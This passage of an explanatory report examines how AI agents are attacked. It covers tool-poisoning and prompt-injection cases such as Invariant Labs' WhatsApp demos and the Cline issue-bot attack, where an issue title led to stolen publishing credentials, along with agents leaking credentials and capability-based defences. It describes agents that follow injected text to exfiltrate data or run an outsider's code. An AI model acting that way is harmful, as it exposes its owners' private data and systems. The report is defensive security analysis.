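0.39 × 0.45 × 0.31 ≈ 0.054, or 5.4%.

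| Servers connected | Some outside text | Some private data | Some way to send data out | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 30% | 20% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 39% | 45% | 31% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 63% | 70% | 52% | 23% |

The multiplication treats the roles as independent, but most servers that fill one role fill no other, so a server that supplies private data usually takes a place that a sender could have filled. Calculating from the reported overlaps gives slightly lower figures of 1.1%, 4.4% and 21%. The undercount matters much more. If each role were twice as common as counted, the estimate for five servers would rise from 5.4% to 25%.

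The estimate also assumes, unrealistically, that users pick servers at random. If a user instead picks one server for finding information, one for software development and one for communication, the census's shares for those categories give about a 6% chance of a complete set, four times the figure for three random servers. A user who picks the best-known servers may be certain to have a complete set. The researchers' main test used a web fetcher, a file reader and Gmail, which they regard as a typical office set-up, and those three fill all the roles. A user with only map and transport servers would never have a complete set, because the census found no such servers that read private data or send it out.

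Many hosts also have their own tools. An agent like OpenClaw with its coding profile can already read files and web pages, so it needs only one server that can send data out to have the full set of capabilities. The fourth column of the table gives the chance of having at least one such server, which is 20% with three servers and 52% with ten. An agent with an unrestricted shell may have the full set without any servers.

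### Whether a complete set leads to a leak

A model that has the tools for a leak may not use them to leak data, so the researchers tested ten sets of three tools, running each set ten times in the code editor Cursor with approvals switched off. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 runs, and nine of the ten sets leaked at least once. The exception combined a web scraper, a work planner and a catalogue of music collections. The researchers think these tools were too unrelated for the model to use together naturally, which would mean that the sets users find most helpful are also the easiest to misuse.

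How often data leaked depended heavily on the model. With the web fetcher, file reader and Gmail, Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. That is a good reason for an owner to use a strong model. But 75 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and the researchers tried only three fixed styles of attack, without adapting them to the models that resisted.

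### A trivia tool that was never called

Every tool in the census's tests was legitimate, and the attack came from a web page or message that one of them fetched. A tool can also be malicious. Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, demonstrated this in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025), using a host connected to a legitimate WhatsApp server and to a second server offering a fact of the day. The user approved the trivia tool while its description was harmless. The next time the trivia server started, it supplied a new description with instructions for using WhatsApp. When the agent next sent a message, it redirected the message to the attacker and attached the user's chat history.

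The attack worked without the agent ever calling the trivia tool, because the tool's description was already in the context. Sandboxing the trivia server would not have prevented this, since the harmful step was an ordinary call to the WhatsApp server. Cursor asked the user to confirm that call, but the window showed an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting, and the stolen history was out of sight to the right.

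Two days later, Invariant Labs added a version with no malicious server, in which instructions in an incoming WhatsApp message caused the agent to leak the user's contacts. The company found this attack slightly harder to carry out, possibly because a tool's results influence models less than its description does. Removing malicious servers would stop the attack that used the trivia tool, but not this one. The WhatsApp server was not malicious in either case, but by itself it brought in outside text, held private data and could send that data out.

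Obviously malicious tools seem to be rare. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined the official public registry of MCP servers in August 2026 and scanned the code of 14,353 of them. The scan found no obvious hidden instructions in tool descriptions. It could have missed disguised ones, and because this detector flagged nothing, Kraishan had no flagged cases to check it against. A remote server may also run different code from what its developer publishes.

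However, the conditions for a switch like the trivia tool's are common. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the host can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the registry keeps no record of tool definitions. A user who reviews a tool on the day of installation may therefore learn little about the tool that the agent has a week later.

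Models can spread credentials between non-malicious tools even without hostile text. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on ordinary office and programming tasks with eight servers, including files, a database, a browser and a shell. The researchers planted fake credentials in the data and searched the models' later tool calls for exact copies. They excluded tasks that required copying everything and counted only those, such as writing a summary or report, where the model could have left the credentials out. The models carried credentials across a boundary, for example from one server to another, in 11.5% to 41.3% of these runs.

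Instructions to protect credentials cut the rate to 0.3% in the best case, but general reminders helped only modestly and the results varied by model. The rate also depended heavily on the path the data took. For GPT-5.4, it ranged from zero for some kinds of task to 74.4% for others. Li and colleagues counted careless copying, often to another place on the user's own system, rather than theft. A key copied into a report leaks when someone shares the report, even if the user has vetted every server.

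### What the protocol and its hosts have added

MCP has let servers label tools by risk since March 2025. Four hints indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. An unlabelled tool counts as the riskier option on all four. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, clients most often use these hints for confirmation prompts. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this use in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent.

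Each hint describes a single tool. A host that skips confirmation for read-only tools will skip it for a feed reader, even though the feed reader brings strangers' text into the context. None of the four hints marks private data, so a host cannot use them to tell whether a set of tools covers all three roles. A malicious server can also mislabel its tools, so hosts must treat hints from untrusted servers as untrusted.

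In the same post, the protocol's maintainers call risk "a property of the session" and write that labels on one tool cannot show what the others make possible. They discuss a stricter kind of host that would detect when outside text had entered the session and, from then on, either block any action that could send data out or ask the user about it. GitHub and OpenAI staff have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity that could support such a rule. The working group's charter on the Model Context Protocol site lists that proposal as a draft.

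The July 2026 version of the standard did not add a limit on which tools a host may offer to one model. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists stricter login checks, a simpler way for servers to handle requests, and a new method for a tool to ask the user for confirmation during a call. These changes are useful, and the last could stop an agent from deleting a database by mistake, but each protects only a single connection or call. The maintainers had already acknowledged in the November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) that the protocol cannot itself enforce its security principles.

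According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), hosts ask the user to confirm each tool call by default, but also offer modes that run all tools, or chosen ones, automatically. The census's researchers cite usage statistics suggesting that about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let everything run without approval. Even users who read every request see only one call at a time, and a single call can look harmless, as Invariant Labs' example shows.

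On-off switches for servers or individual tools come closer to limiting combinations. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found some form of them in 77.2% of applications. The most common arrangement, in 40.0%, was a log of calls plus a list of allowed tools, with no approval step while the agent worked. A careful user could switch WhatsApp off before connecting a trivia server, but would first have to recognize that the two are dangerous together. Hosts gave little help with this. As of March 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, none let users filter tools by their risk hints or displayed the hints when asking for approval.

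A host could in principle warn the user when a new server completes a risky combination of tools, since it already holds the full list. The warnings would need reliable labels on the tools and would have to be rare enough for people to read them. If a host applied the protocol's cautious defaults to every unlabelled tool, it would warn about nearly everything. Otherwise it would have to rely on descriptions from thousands of providers, who can change them after the user has agreed.

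## The Cline issue-sorting bot and the release credentials

An AI agent's list of tools can look safe and still leave a route to something dangerous that isn't on the list. Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding assistant of the same name, used an AI bot to sort incoming bug reports. The bot did not hold the company's credentials for publishing software, but *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed that an outsider could use it to reach them. In February 2026, somebody used one of these credentials to release an unauthorised version of Cline.

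### Two jobs and one cache

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where users report bugs by opening "issues". On 21 December 2025 the developers added an automated job that started Claude whenever anyone opened an issue, so that users got a first response without waiting for a person. The job copied the issue's title directly into Claude's instructions. Claude could read and change files, fetch web pages and run shell commands.

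This was a bundled agent, but its job had few permissions. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the job could do little more than read the project's code and write to issues. The only secret it could reach directly was the key used to bill its use of Claude. In *6th March 2026*, Willison (2026) also notes that the job had no access to the publishing secrets, which should have limited the damage from a prompt injection.

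A separate job, which did not need to read issues, published a test version of Cline every night. It held credentials for npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, and for two marketplaces that distribute editor extensions.

Both jobs used the same cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs don't have to download them again. At the time, GitHub let any job running on a project's main branch write to this cache, even if the job didn't normally use it. An outsider who could run commands through the bot could therefore replace files that the nightly job would later load, and so run code with access to the publishing credentials.

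Cline used a third process for production releases, which did not use the cache and required a maintainer to approve each release. Neither precaution helped much, because the nightly credentials could also publish production releases. The two marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher rather than to one extension, and on npm Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of Cline's repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 ran the outsider's code in every attempt. The slightly newer Opus 4.6 had resisted attacks in Irarrázaval's email challenge, but there it had been instructed not to run commands for the senders. Cline, by contrast, had given its bot a shell to use when handling strangers' reports, and the planted request looked like routine preparation for that work.

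### From the first report to the unauthorised release

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting bot |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Three more attempts to reach Cline bring no answer beyond a ticket number |
| 28 January (UTC) | An unknown account opens an issue with a planted request |
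| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests altered cache files |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; within 30 minutes Cline removes the bot and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous emailer claims to hold working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline states that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm |
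| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

The statement of 11 February was wrong. When Cline's staff replaced the npm credential, they had deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active credentials, but that page did not list the exposed one. Cline had also audited every release up to 9 February and correctly found nothing unauthorised, but that audit could not show whether somebody still held a credential for later use.

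The only change in version 2.3.0 was an added line that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. Security companies disagreed about how serious the attack was. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, calls OpenClaw especially dangerous to install in secret because it has broad access to the computer. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, thinks the attack had "more the character of a prank" and points out that the package never started OpenClaw's background service.

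Plate is right about this package, but the low rating reflects only what the intruder chose to do. With the same credential, the intruder could have published a release containing any code, and it would have run on the computers of the developers who installed it.

StepSecurity, which published Likhith's report, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, but the release stayed up for about eight hours and npm recorded roughly 4,000 downloads. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* counts each download as a machine, which goes beyond the evidence because automated build systems also download packages, often repeatedly. The total is also close to ordinary traffic. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days to 17 February, or about 4,650 every eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations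 that day, so some people certainly did install the package.

Deprecating a version warns people against it but does not delete it, and Plate found that the file could still be downloaded afterwards. Cline revoked the right credential the same day. In its advisory, Cline told users to update and to check separately for OpenClaw.

### Who did it

The content of the package, the use of a compromised npm credential and the flaw in the bot are all established, but how the attacker obtained the credential is not. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* states that nobody has publicly confirmed the method, and Cline's post-mortem describes the route through the cache only as one an attacker could have used.

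The circumstantial evidence for that route is strong. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted issue of 28 January from a public archive. Its title closely followed text that Khan had used in tests on a then-public copy of the repository. The issue appeared 12 days before Khan published the flaw, so the publication cannot have prompted it. The nightly failures began three days after the issue appeared. Khan considers the bot the most obvious way in, though not a certain one.

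Bargury goes further and concludes, with "high confidence", that the owner of the account behind this issue stole the credentials and later published the package. He thinks the owner was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, because the package did no damage and the owner had just been probing a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters.

The attempt of 28 January is well documented, but its link to the release three weeks later is an inference. Bargury presents no record connecting the account to the npm credential, and anyone with a GitHub account could have exploited the flaw for seven weeks. A second person could have done so, or received the credential from the first. The motive is even less certain. The anonymous email of 10 February might have been a warning from someone who wanted the flaw fixed, but a bug hunter who only wanted to show that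 it was real had no need to install software on strangers' computers. Khan denies testing anything on Cline's own repository, and Bargury also treats the attacker as someone other than Khan.

### Shared state beneath separate contexts

Cline had taken many of the precautions recommended in the earlier cases. The bot read strangers' text but could not publish, and publishing ran in a separate job that did not read such text. Counting routes as for the agent with eight tools gives the bot no route to the publishing credentials, because no tool in its context had access to them.

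That count covers only what passes through a context. In Gemini, a stranger's text in the calendar could affect the home controls because one model read the text and then issued the command. At Cline, the planted text had to manipulate a model only once. After that, ordinary code moved through the cache, and the nightly job ran it along with everything else there. A model with perfect resistance to injection would have made no difference in the nightly job, because the job didn't need a model to run the code.

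Security researchers knew about this weakness before AI was involved. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) describes how an attacker can use the cache to move from one automated job to another. Outsiders previously had to get their code into one of the jobs by some means such as contributing it to the project or taking over a maintainer's account, but the bot let them do it by writing an issue title.

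A separate context therefore protects a credential only if storage, caches and credentials are separate too. The same problem could easily arise on a personal computer. Suppose an owner runs one agent for social feeds and another for mail, with separate conversations but under the same user account. If the feed agent has an unrestricted shell, it can read the mail agent's saved password or alter a script that the mail agent runs every morning, and neither action would appear in the mail agent's context.

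The nightly credentials were a second case of sharing, since anyone who held them could publish a production release without the maintainer's approval.

### Which change would have broken the chain

The table assumes that the credential leaked through the bot and the cache. Some of the costs are estimates because Cline has not published figures for them.

| Change | Protects the nightly credentials? | Prevents the release of 17 February? | Cost |
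|---|---|---|---|
| No shell or file-writing tools for the bot | Yes | Yes | The bot cannot run code to check a bug |
| Nightly job ignores the cache | Yes | Yes | A few minutes per build |
| Bot's job can read the cache but not write to it | Yes | Yes | Some projects need an extra job to fill the cache |
| Separate publishing identity for nightly versions | No | Yes | Nightly users move to another package |
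| npm accepts only short-lived credentials | Not during a build | Yes | Maintainers cannot publish with a stored credential |

Removing the shell would have stopped the attack at its first step. Khan recommended limiting the bot to reading files and making the few GitHub calls it needed. The bot could still have sorted reports, found the relevant code and written replies. It could not have reproduced bugs by running the program, which could be a real loss for a coding project, though nothing Cline has published suggests that the bot depended on this. The shell was probably there because the bot had no tool made specifically for GitHub and may have needed the shell to post replies. Cline ended up removing the bot altogether while it worked on a safer design, and so lost far more usefulness than it would have with a narrower tool list.

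Cline lost even less by giving up the cache. Khan argued that the integrity of a release matters more than a few minutes of build time, and Cline removed caching from the jobs that handle publishing credentials.

GitHub later found a way to keep most of the benefit. On 26 June, it announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that a job that someone outside the project can trigger, and that would share the main branch's cache, can now read from that cache but not write to it. GitHub calls this an application of least privilege. Cline's bot fits the description, since anyone could start it by opening an issue. Under this rule, the bot could still read files cached by the release job but could not change what the release job reads. A few projects lose some caching unless they add a trusted job to save the files. The restriction protects only against tampering, so it would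 not help if the shared cache held secrets that the less trusted job could read.

Cline was already using short-lived credentials. Likhith reports that all earlier legitimate releases used npm's "trusted publishing", in which a build job proves its identity and receives a temporary credential. But as far as Plate could tell from npm's records, Cline had never disabled publishing with older, long-lived credentials. Disabling it would have made the stolen credential useless by 17 February, and Cline would have lost little beyond the option of publishing by hand in an emergency. This would have protected only npm, however, and the nightly job also held credentials for the two editor marketplaces.

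A short credential lifetime also doesn't help if the attacker's code is running inside the release job, because the job can request a new credential whenever it needs one. This happened to the software project TanStack on 11 May 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that attackers used an altered cache to obtain temporary publishing credentials and released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, without stealing any npm credentials beforehand.

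If Cline could have made only one of these changes, keeping the cache out of the nightly job would have protected its releases best. This adds minutes to the job, but it prevents every other job in the project from using the cache to tamper with a release, including any bot that someone later adds with too many tools. Restricting the bot would have blocked attacks only through that bot, but it would also have protected the bot's own Claude key, which the cache change leaves exposed. An outsider with shell access could read that key without reaching the release job.

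## What capability-based operating systems offer

The job that ran Cline's issue-sorting bot could change files that the release job would later load, simply because it ran on the project's main branch, though sorting bug reports didn't require that permission. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning permission a program can use because of who runs it, without naming where the permission came from. Operating system designers faced the same problem in the 1970s, and some designed systems in which a program can access only the resources that someone has explicitly given it.

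### The compiler and the billing file

The best-known case comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, about eleven years after it happened, and changed some inessential details. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. If a customer named a file, the compiler would write debugging notes there. It also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and kept them in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

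The directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging notes there. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system allowed the request because it came from a licensed program, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. While it ran, it had permissions from two sources:

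| Source of permission | Statistics file | Billing file | Customer's own files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler's licence | Write | Write | None |
| Customer's account | None | None | Write |

The compiler was supposed to use its licence for the statistics and the customer's permission for the notes, but it could not specify which one applied to a request. The operating system allowed any request that either one permitted.

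None of the obvious repairs would have worked. Stopping the compiler from writing outside the customer's directory would have removed a useful feature. Banning the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files in its directory exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy points out that the code for writing the notes was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the staff added the licence, just as an agent's shell becomes more dangerous when its owner adds a feed reader. Tymshare eventually let programs declare which of their two authorities they were using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

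Least privilege, a principle from the same decade, would have helped. The compiler needed to write to one file, but its licence covered a whole directory. A licence for the statistics file alone would have protected the bills, though a customer could still have ruined the statistics file by naming it.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives a simplified version of the confused deputy problem in which the compiler writes the billing records itself. The compiler needs access to the billing file to do its job, so nobody can take that access away, but it uses the access for the wrong purpose. Least privilege limits the damage a deputy can do, but it doesn't help the deputy keep track of whose request it is serving.

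### Joining a name to a permission

In operating systems, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. Unlike a file name, which anyone who learns it can type, a program can get a capability only by creating the resource or by receiving the capability from someone who already has it.

In a capability-based version of the Tymshare system, the staff give the compiler a capability to the statistics file when they install it. A customer who wants debugging notes passes the compiler a capability to an output file. The compiler uses the first capability to write its statistics and the second to write the notes. The customer has no capability to the billing file, so cannot pass one, and typing the file's name has no effect. The compiler no longer has to judge whether the customer's choice of file is acceptable.

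Most operating systems instead use access lists, in which each file has a list of the people who may use it. In the table above, each column is an access list and each row is a list of one party's capabilities. Miller and colleagues reject the view of many researchers that the two designs are equivalent because they contain the same entries. They argue that a table shows who has which permission at one moment but leaves out how programs refer to files and how permissions change.

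In practice, access lists name user accounts rather than programs, because programs start and stop too often to keep a list of them current. Every program a person starts therefore gets all of that person's permissions. A capability system can treat each running program separately, so a person could start a program with access to one document and nothing else. By contrast, when an OpenClaw agent runs outside a sandbox, its shell commands run with the permissions of its owner's account.

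Miller and colleagues also answer two common criticisms. The first is that capabilities spread without control, because a program can pass them on to others. In the systems they defend, a program can pass a capability only to another program that it already has a capability to contact. If no chain of capabilities connects the agent that reads a social feed and the mail agent in either direction, neither can pass anything to the other.

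The other criticism is that nobody can take a capability back. The usual solution is a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the real resource. Suppose an owner wants an agent to read a mailbox for one afternoon. The owner gives the agent a capability to a forwarder and keeps the power to switch the forwarder off. When the owner switches it off that evening, the agent's capability stops working, and so do any copies the agent has passed on.

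*Capability Myths Demolished* is a work of advocacy, and Shapiro had helped develop EROS, one of the systems it defends. The USENIX Security conference rejected the paper, as Miller (2003) reported at the time in *Notice of New Thread*. Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list post also titled *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes a subscriber who admired the paper but thought that it "cheats a bit" by answering criticisms with extensions to the basic model. That fairly describes the forwarder, but forwarders date from 1974 and working systems have used them, so the complaint is mostly about what should count as a capability system.

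### KeyKOS and Capsicum

Hardy went on to work on KeyKOS, an operating system built entirely on capabilities. It has directories and other familiar features, but programs reach them only through capabilities. The designers had feared that storing all the capabilities would take up most of the machine's memory. According to Hardy, their systems ran fast, and they were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. Hardy was the senior architect at the company behind KeyKOS, and he gives no measurements to support these claims.

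Hardy also warned that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. But few people will replace their operating system, and *Capsicum* (2010), by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, showed that a mixture could work. It added capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. One motive was the web browser, which, much like a personal agent, has access to everything its user owns while it processes pages and images from strangers.

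When a Unix program opens a file or a network connection, it receives a numbered handle. Capsicum turns these handles into capabilities. A program first opens what it needs in the ordinary way. It then enters "capability mode", which it cannot leave and which any program it starts will inherit. From that point it cannot open files by name, contact new network addresses or look up other running programs. It keeps the handles it already has, and its developer can restrict each one, for instance to reading only, by choosing from about 60 rights. A handle can also cover a directory, which lets the program open files inside that directory but not outside it.

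The researchers tried this on tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic. Its code for interpreting packets had a long history of security flaws, and anyone who can send a packet can try to exploit them. The researchers added two lines that put the program into capability mode after it opened its packet source and before it read any packets. A malicious packet could still take over the program, but the program could no longer open the user's files.

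Even this small change had complications. The program could still read the user's keystrokes through a keyboard handle it had inherited, so the researchers added a few lines of code to restrict that handle. The program also could no longer translate network addresses into names, because the lookup code tried to open a settings file only when first used, after the program had lost access to it. The researchers solved this by sending the lookups to a separate local service.

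Their changes to gzip, which compresses files, were larger. They moved the risky compression code into a separate restricted process, which took 409 more lines, about 16% of the program. The restriction adds a fixed 2.4 milliseconds to each run. At first the new version seemed faster than the old one, which puzzled them. They then found that they had forgotten to pass the user's chosen compression level to the separate process, so it was doing an easier job than the user had asked for, and nothing had reported an error. An agent divided into parts could also fail without reporting an error if one part lacks a detail that only another part has read.

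Sandboxing Google's Chromium browser with Capsicum took about 100 lines of code, compared with 200 to 22,350 lines for the browser's sandboxes on other systems. The comparison somewhat overstates Capsicum's advantage, because Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into separate processes, and the number of lines is a poor measure of how well a sandbox works. Still, it shows that the operating system can make separation much easier for developers.

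An agent could follow the same order of events as tcpdump. The runtime would work out from the user's request which handles the task needs, close everything else, and only then let the model read outside text. But an agent's needs are much harder to predict than those of a program that displays packets. Pirch and colleagues note that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and the context. A runtime that closes too much will produce failures like the missing names in tcpdump, and users who meet them tend to turn the restriction off, as the complaints about OpenClaw's smaller tool profile suggest.

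Capsicum would suit many of the programs an agent starts, such as one that unpacks a stranger's attachment. But it cannot separate the stranger's text from the owner's private data within the model's context, because it controls what a process may open, and the process that assembles the context already contains both.

### Qubes OS and the work of dividing a computer

Developers use Capsicum to divide their programs, while users of Qubes OS, a free desktop operating system, divide their computers into virtual machines called qubes. Each qube has its own purpose and level of trust. Qubes OS's *Introduction* explains that the windows of all qubes appear on one desktop, with coloured markings that the programs inside cannot fake. A new installation comes with qubes named work, personal, untrusted and vault, according to Qubes OS's *Getting started*. The vault qube has no network connection.

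This is a coarser division than Hardy wanted. Programs inside a qube run much as they would on an ordinary computer, and Qubes OS's *Security design goals* states that the system does not try to isolate them from one another. A malicious web page can take over the browser in the untrusted qube as easily as it could anywhere else. It can then reach everything else in that qube, but not the documents in the vault.

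To move a file between qubes, the user selects it in one qube and chooses the destination in a window belonging to a separate administrative qube. The file arrives in a folder reserved for files from the sending qube. The sending qube cannot overwrite other files at the destination, and no third qube can intercept the copy. The user's choice of destination both names the receiving qube and permits the transfer, much as a capability would.

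A file can still be dangerous to open after a controlled copy. Qubes OS's *How to copy and move files* gives the example of an innocent-looking picture that exploits a flaw in the program that displays it, and therefore advises users to copy only from more trusted qubes to less trusted ones.

Agents would struggle to follow that rule, because much of what people want from them requires breaking it. An agent may read a web page and then update its owner's calendar, or read a stranger's email and then look for a file. The danger is also greater with agents. A picture can do harm only if the program that opens it has a flaw, which a programmer can repair, but ordinary text can mislead a language model because responding to text is its normal function.

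Qubes OS's *How to organize your qubes* (2022) illustrates the work involved through three fictional users, based on interviews and surveys of real users and developers. Alice, a programmer, keeps separate qubes for each client's code, her mail accounts, social media and several kinds of private document. Running many qubes at once takes a lot of memory, so she sometimes combines those for building and testing when further separation isn't worth the trouble. Bob, a journalist with little technical knowledge, had a colleague set up the system for him.

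Carol, an investor, comes closest to dividing her computer into risk tiers. She gives each bank and broker its own qube, which can connect only to that institution's website, but keeps all her credit cards in one. She thinks an intruder could do little with her online card accounts and that the law protects her better against card fraud, and she has too many cards to manage a qube for each. She separates accounts where the worst outcome would be ruinous and accepts some mixing where it would be a nuisance. An agent's owner could apply the same test to tools. These examples come from the project that promotes Qubes, so its admissions about memory and hassle are credible.

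Alice also keeps the private keys with which she signs mail and code in an offline vault. When her mail program needs a signature, it sends a request to the vault, which signs the message and returns the result. An intruder in the mail qube could not copy the keys, although they could presumably request signatures for as long as they stayed there. This arrangement would transfer well to agents, whose runtime could hold the owner's passwords and use them on the model's behalf.

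Qubes would also have prevented the kind of sharing that undid Cline's precautions. Running a feed agent and a mail agent in separate qubes, rather than under the same user account, would keep the feed agent's shell from reading the mail agent's saved password. But this protection depends on a person deciding what to copy between the qubes. If the owner lets one agent operate both, the model makes that decision, and a stranger's post can influence it.

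### Four agents compared with an operating system

Pirch and colleagues compare agents with operating systems part by part. The runtime corresponds to the kernel, the core of the operating system that decides what every program may do. Tools correspond to the requests that programs make to the kernel, and skills to the programs themselves. The context corresponds to memory, and the heartbeat to the scheduler. The researchers treat the model as an untrusted user, whom an outsider may deceive at any time. The runtime should therefore enforce its rules whatever the model requests, just as a kernel does not rely on its users' good judgment.

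They then tested four agents against this standard: OpenClaw; IronClaw, a reimplementation with security as its main goal; Nanobot, whose core has fewer than 6,000 lines of code; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. All four put trusted and untrusted data into one model context. The researchers tried 16 attacks, delivered through a malicious skill or messages from someone the agent already accepted, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The table leaves out attacks that did not apply to an agent.

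| What the attacks attempted | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected commands or downloaded programs | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Cross between users, between skills or into memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reach protected code, settings or credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Send messages or fetch pages without limits | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
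| Tamper with logs or evade the audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The sandboxes blocked most attacks on protected code, settings and credentials. OpenClaw, which leaves its sandbox off by default, lost all five of these contests, while the other three agents together lost two of 15. (The researchers had switched on Nanobot's sandbox, which is also off by default.) Those three agents lost 11 of 13 contests in the second row. In the simplest of those attacks, which worked against all four agents, one user told the agent a secret and another user asked for it.

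NemoClaw allows the closest comparison, because it runs OpenClaw inside a container. The container stopped five of the 16 attacks: four on code, settings and credentials, and one that fetched an arbitrary web page. It stopped none of the five that crossed between users, between skills or into memory, because those took place inside the container, where the agent was still undivided. The two set-ups also used different chat services, but that is unlikely to explain such a clear pattern.

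The main tests used an open model, Qwen3.5. When the researchers repeated them with GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to five for OpenClaw and only from seven to six for IronClaw. They conclude that the choice of model makes a negligible difference to a substantial part of the attacks, which fits IronClaw's results well but OpenClaw's rather poorly. OpenClaw's lower count with GPT-5.5 probably doesn't mean it is safer than IronClaw. The researchers adapted some attacks to the newer models but stopped refining those on OpenClaw to save money, which may explain much of the gap.

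Pirch and colleagues suggest dividing the context by giving each tool call a fresh context that contains only the data it needs, with defined channels for input and output. They did not build this, although versions of it have been tried in systems such as IsolateGPT.

The comparison is weakest where it treats the model as a user. A kernel protects users from one another but lets each user delete their own files. With a personal agent, the owner's files and accounts at risk are the ones the agent is supposed to use. The model is more like Hardy's compiler than Hardy's customer, because it has real authority and acts on requests from several people. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) therefore calls agents confused deputies "by construction".

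### An agent with two legitimate handles

Suppose an agent has two capabilities, one to read its owner's tax folder and one to post in a club's online forum. The owner granted both for good reasons. A stranger's post in the forum asks members to introduce themselves and mention their income, so the agent looks up its owner's income in the tax folder and posts it. A capability system would have allowed every step, because nobody forged a reference and the agent used only capabilities the owner had granted, although it used one for the wrong purpose.

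Miller and colleagues anticipated this problem for ordinary programs. They write that removing ambient authority makes it possible to avoid confused deputies but does not guarantee it. They compare capabilities to keys. Someone who tries every key on the ring until a door opens can still open the wrong door for a stranger, so a deputy has to remember what each capability is for.

The compiler could easily keep the purposes of its two handles separate because its programmer wrote one instruction that sends statistics to the first and another that sends notes to the second. No customer could change those instructions by choosing an odd file name. An agent has no such fixed instructions. Its model chooses a handle at every step, and its only record of what each handle is for is text in the same context as the stranger's post. A label such as "for tax questions only" may well help, as a few lines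 of instructions seem to have helped in Irarrázaval's email challenge, but the model can still fail to follow it.

This objection is correct, but capabilities still help against the many attacks that need the agent to reach something an outsider has named, such as an email address, a phone number or a file. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the WhatsApp tool accepted any phone number, so the planted text could redirect the user's chat history to the attacker. If the agent had held only a capability to write to the friend the user had mentioned, it could not have messaged the attacker's number. At worst, the friend would have received some old messages. However, the user must grant a new capability before the agent can write to anyone new. A contact picker outside the model's control could do this in one step, like the window in which a Qubes user chooses where to send a file.

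The tax folder and the forum need a different remedy, because the agent needs both handles at some point, though perhaps not at the same time. Iyer and Babu apply this idea to tools with a system that shows the model a risky tool only when the tool is on the shortest route to the user's goal and a trusted source, such as a confirmation from the user, has authorised its use. In tests on their own benchmark, the system eliminated the risky calls that injected text was meant to cause, and agents could still finish tasks that needed an authorised tool. The defence failed when injected text could forge the authorisation.

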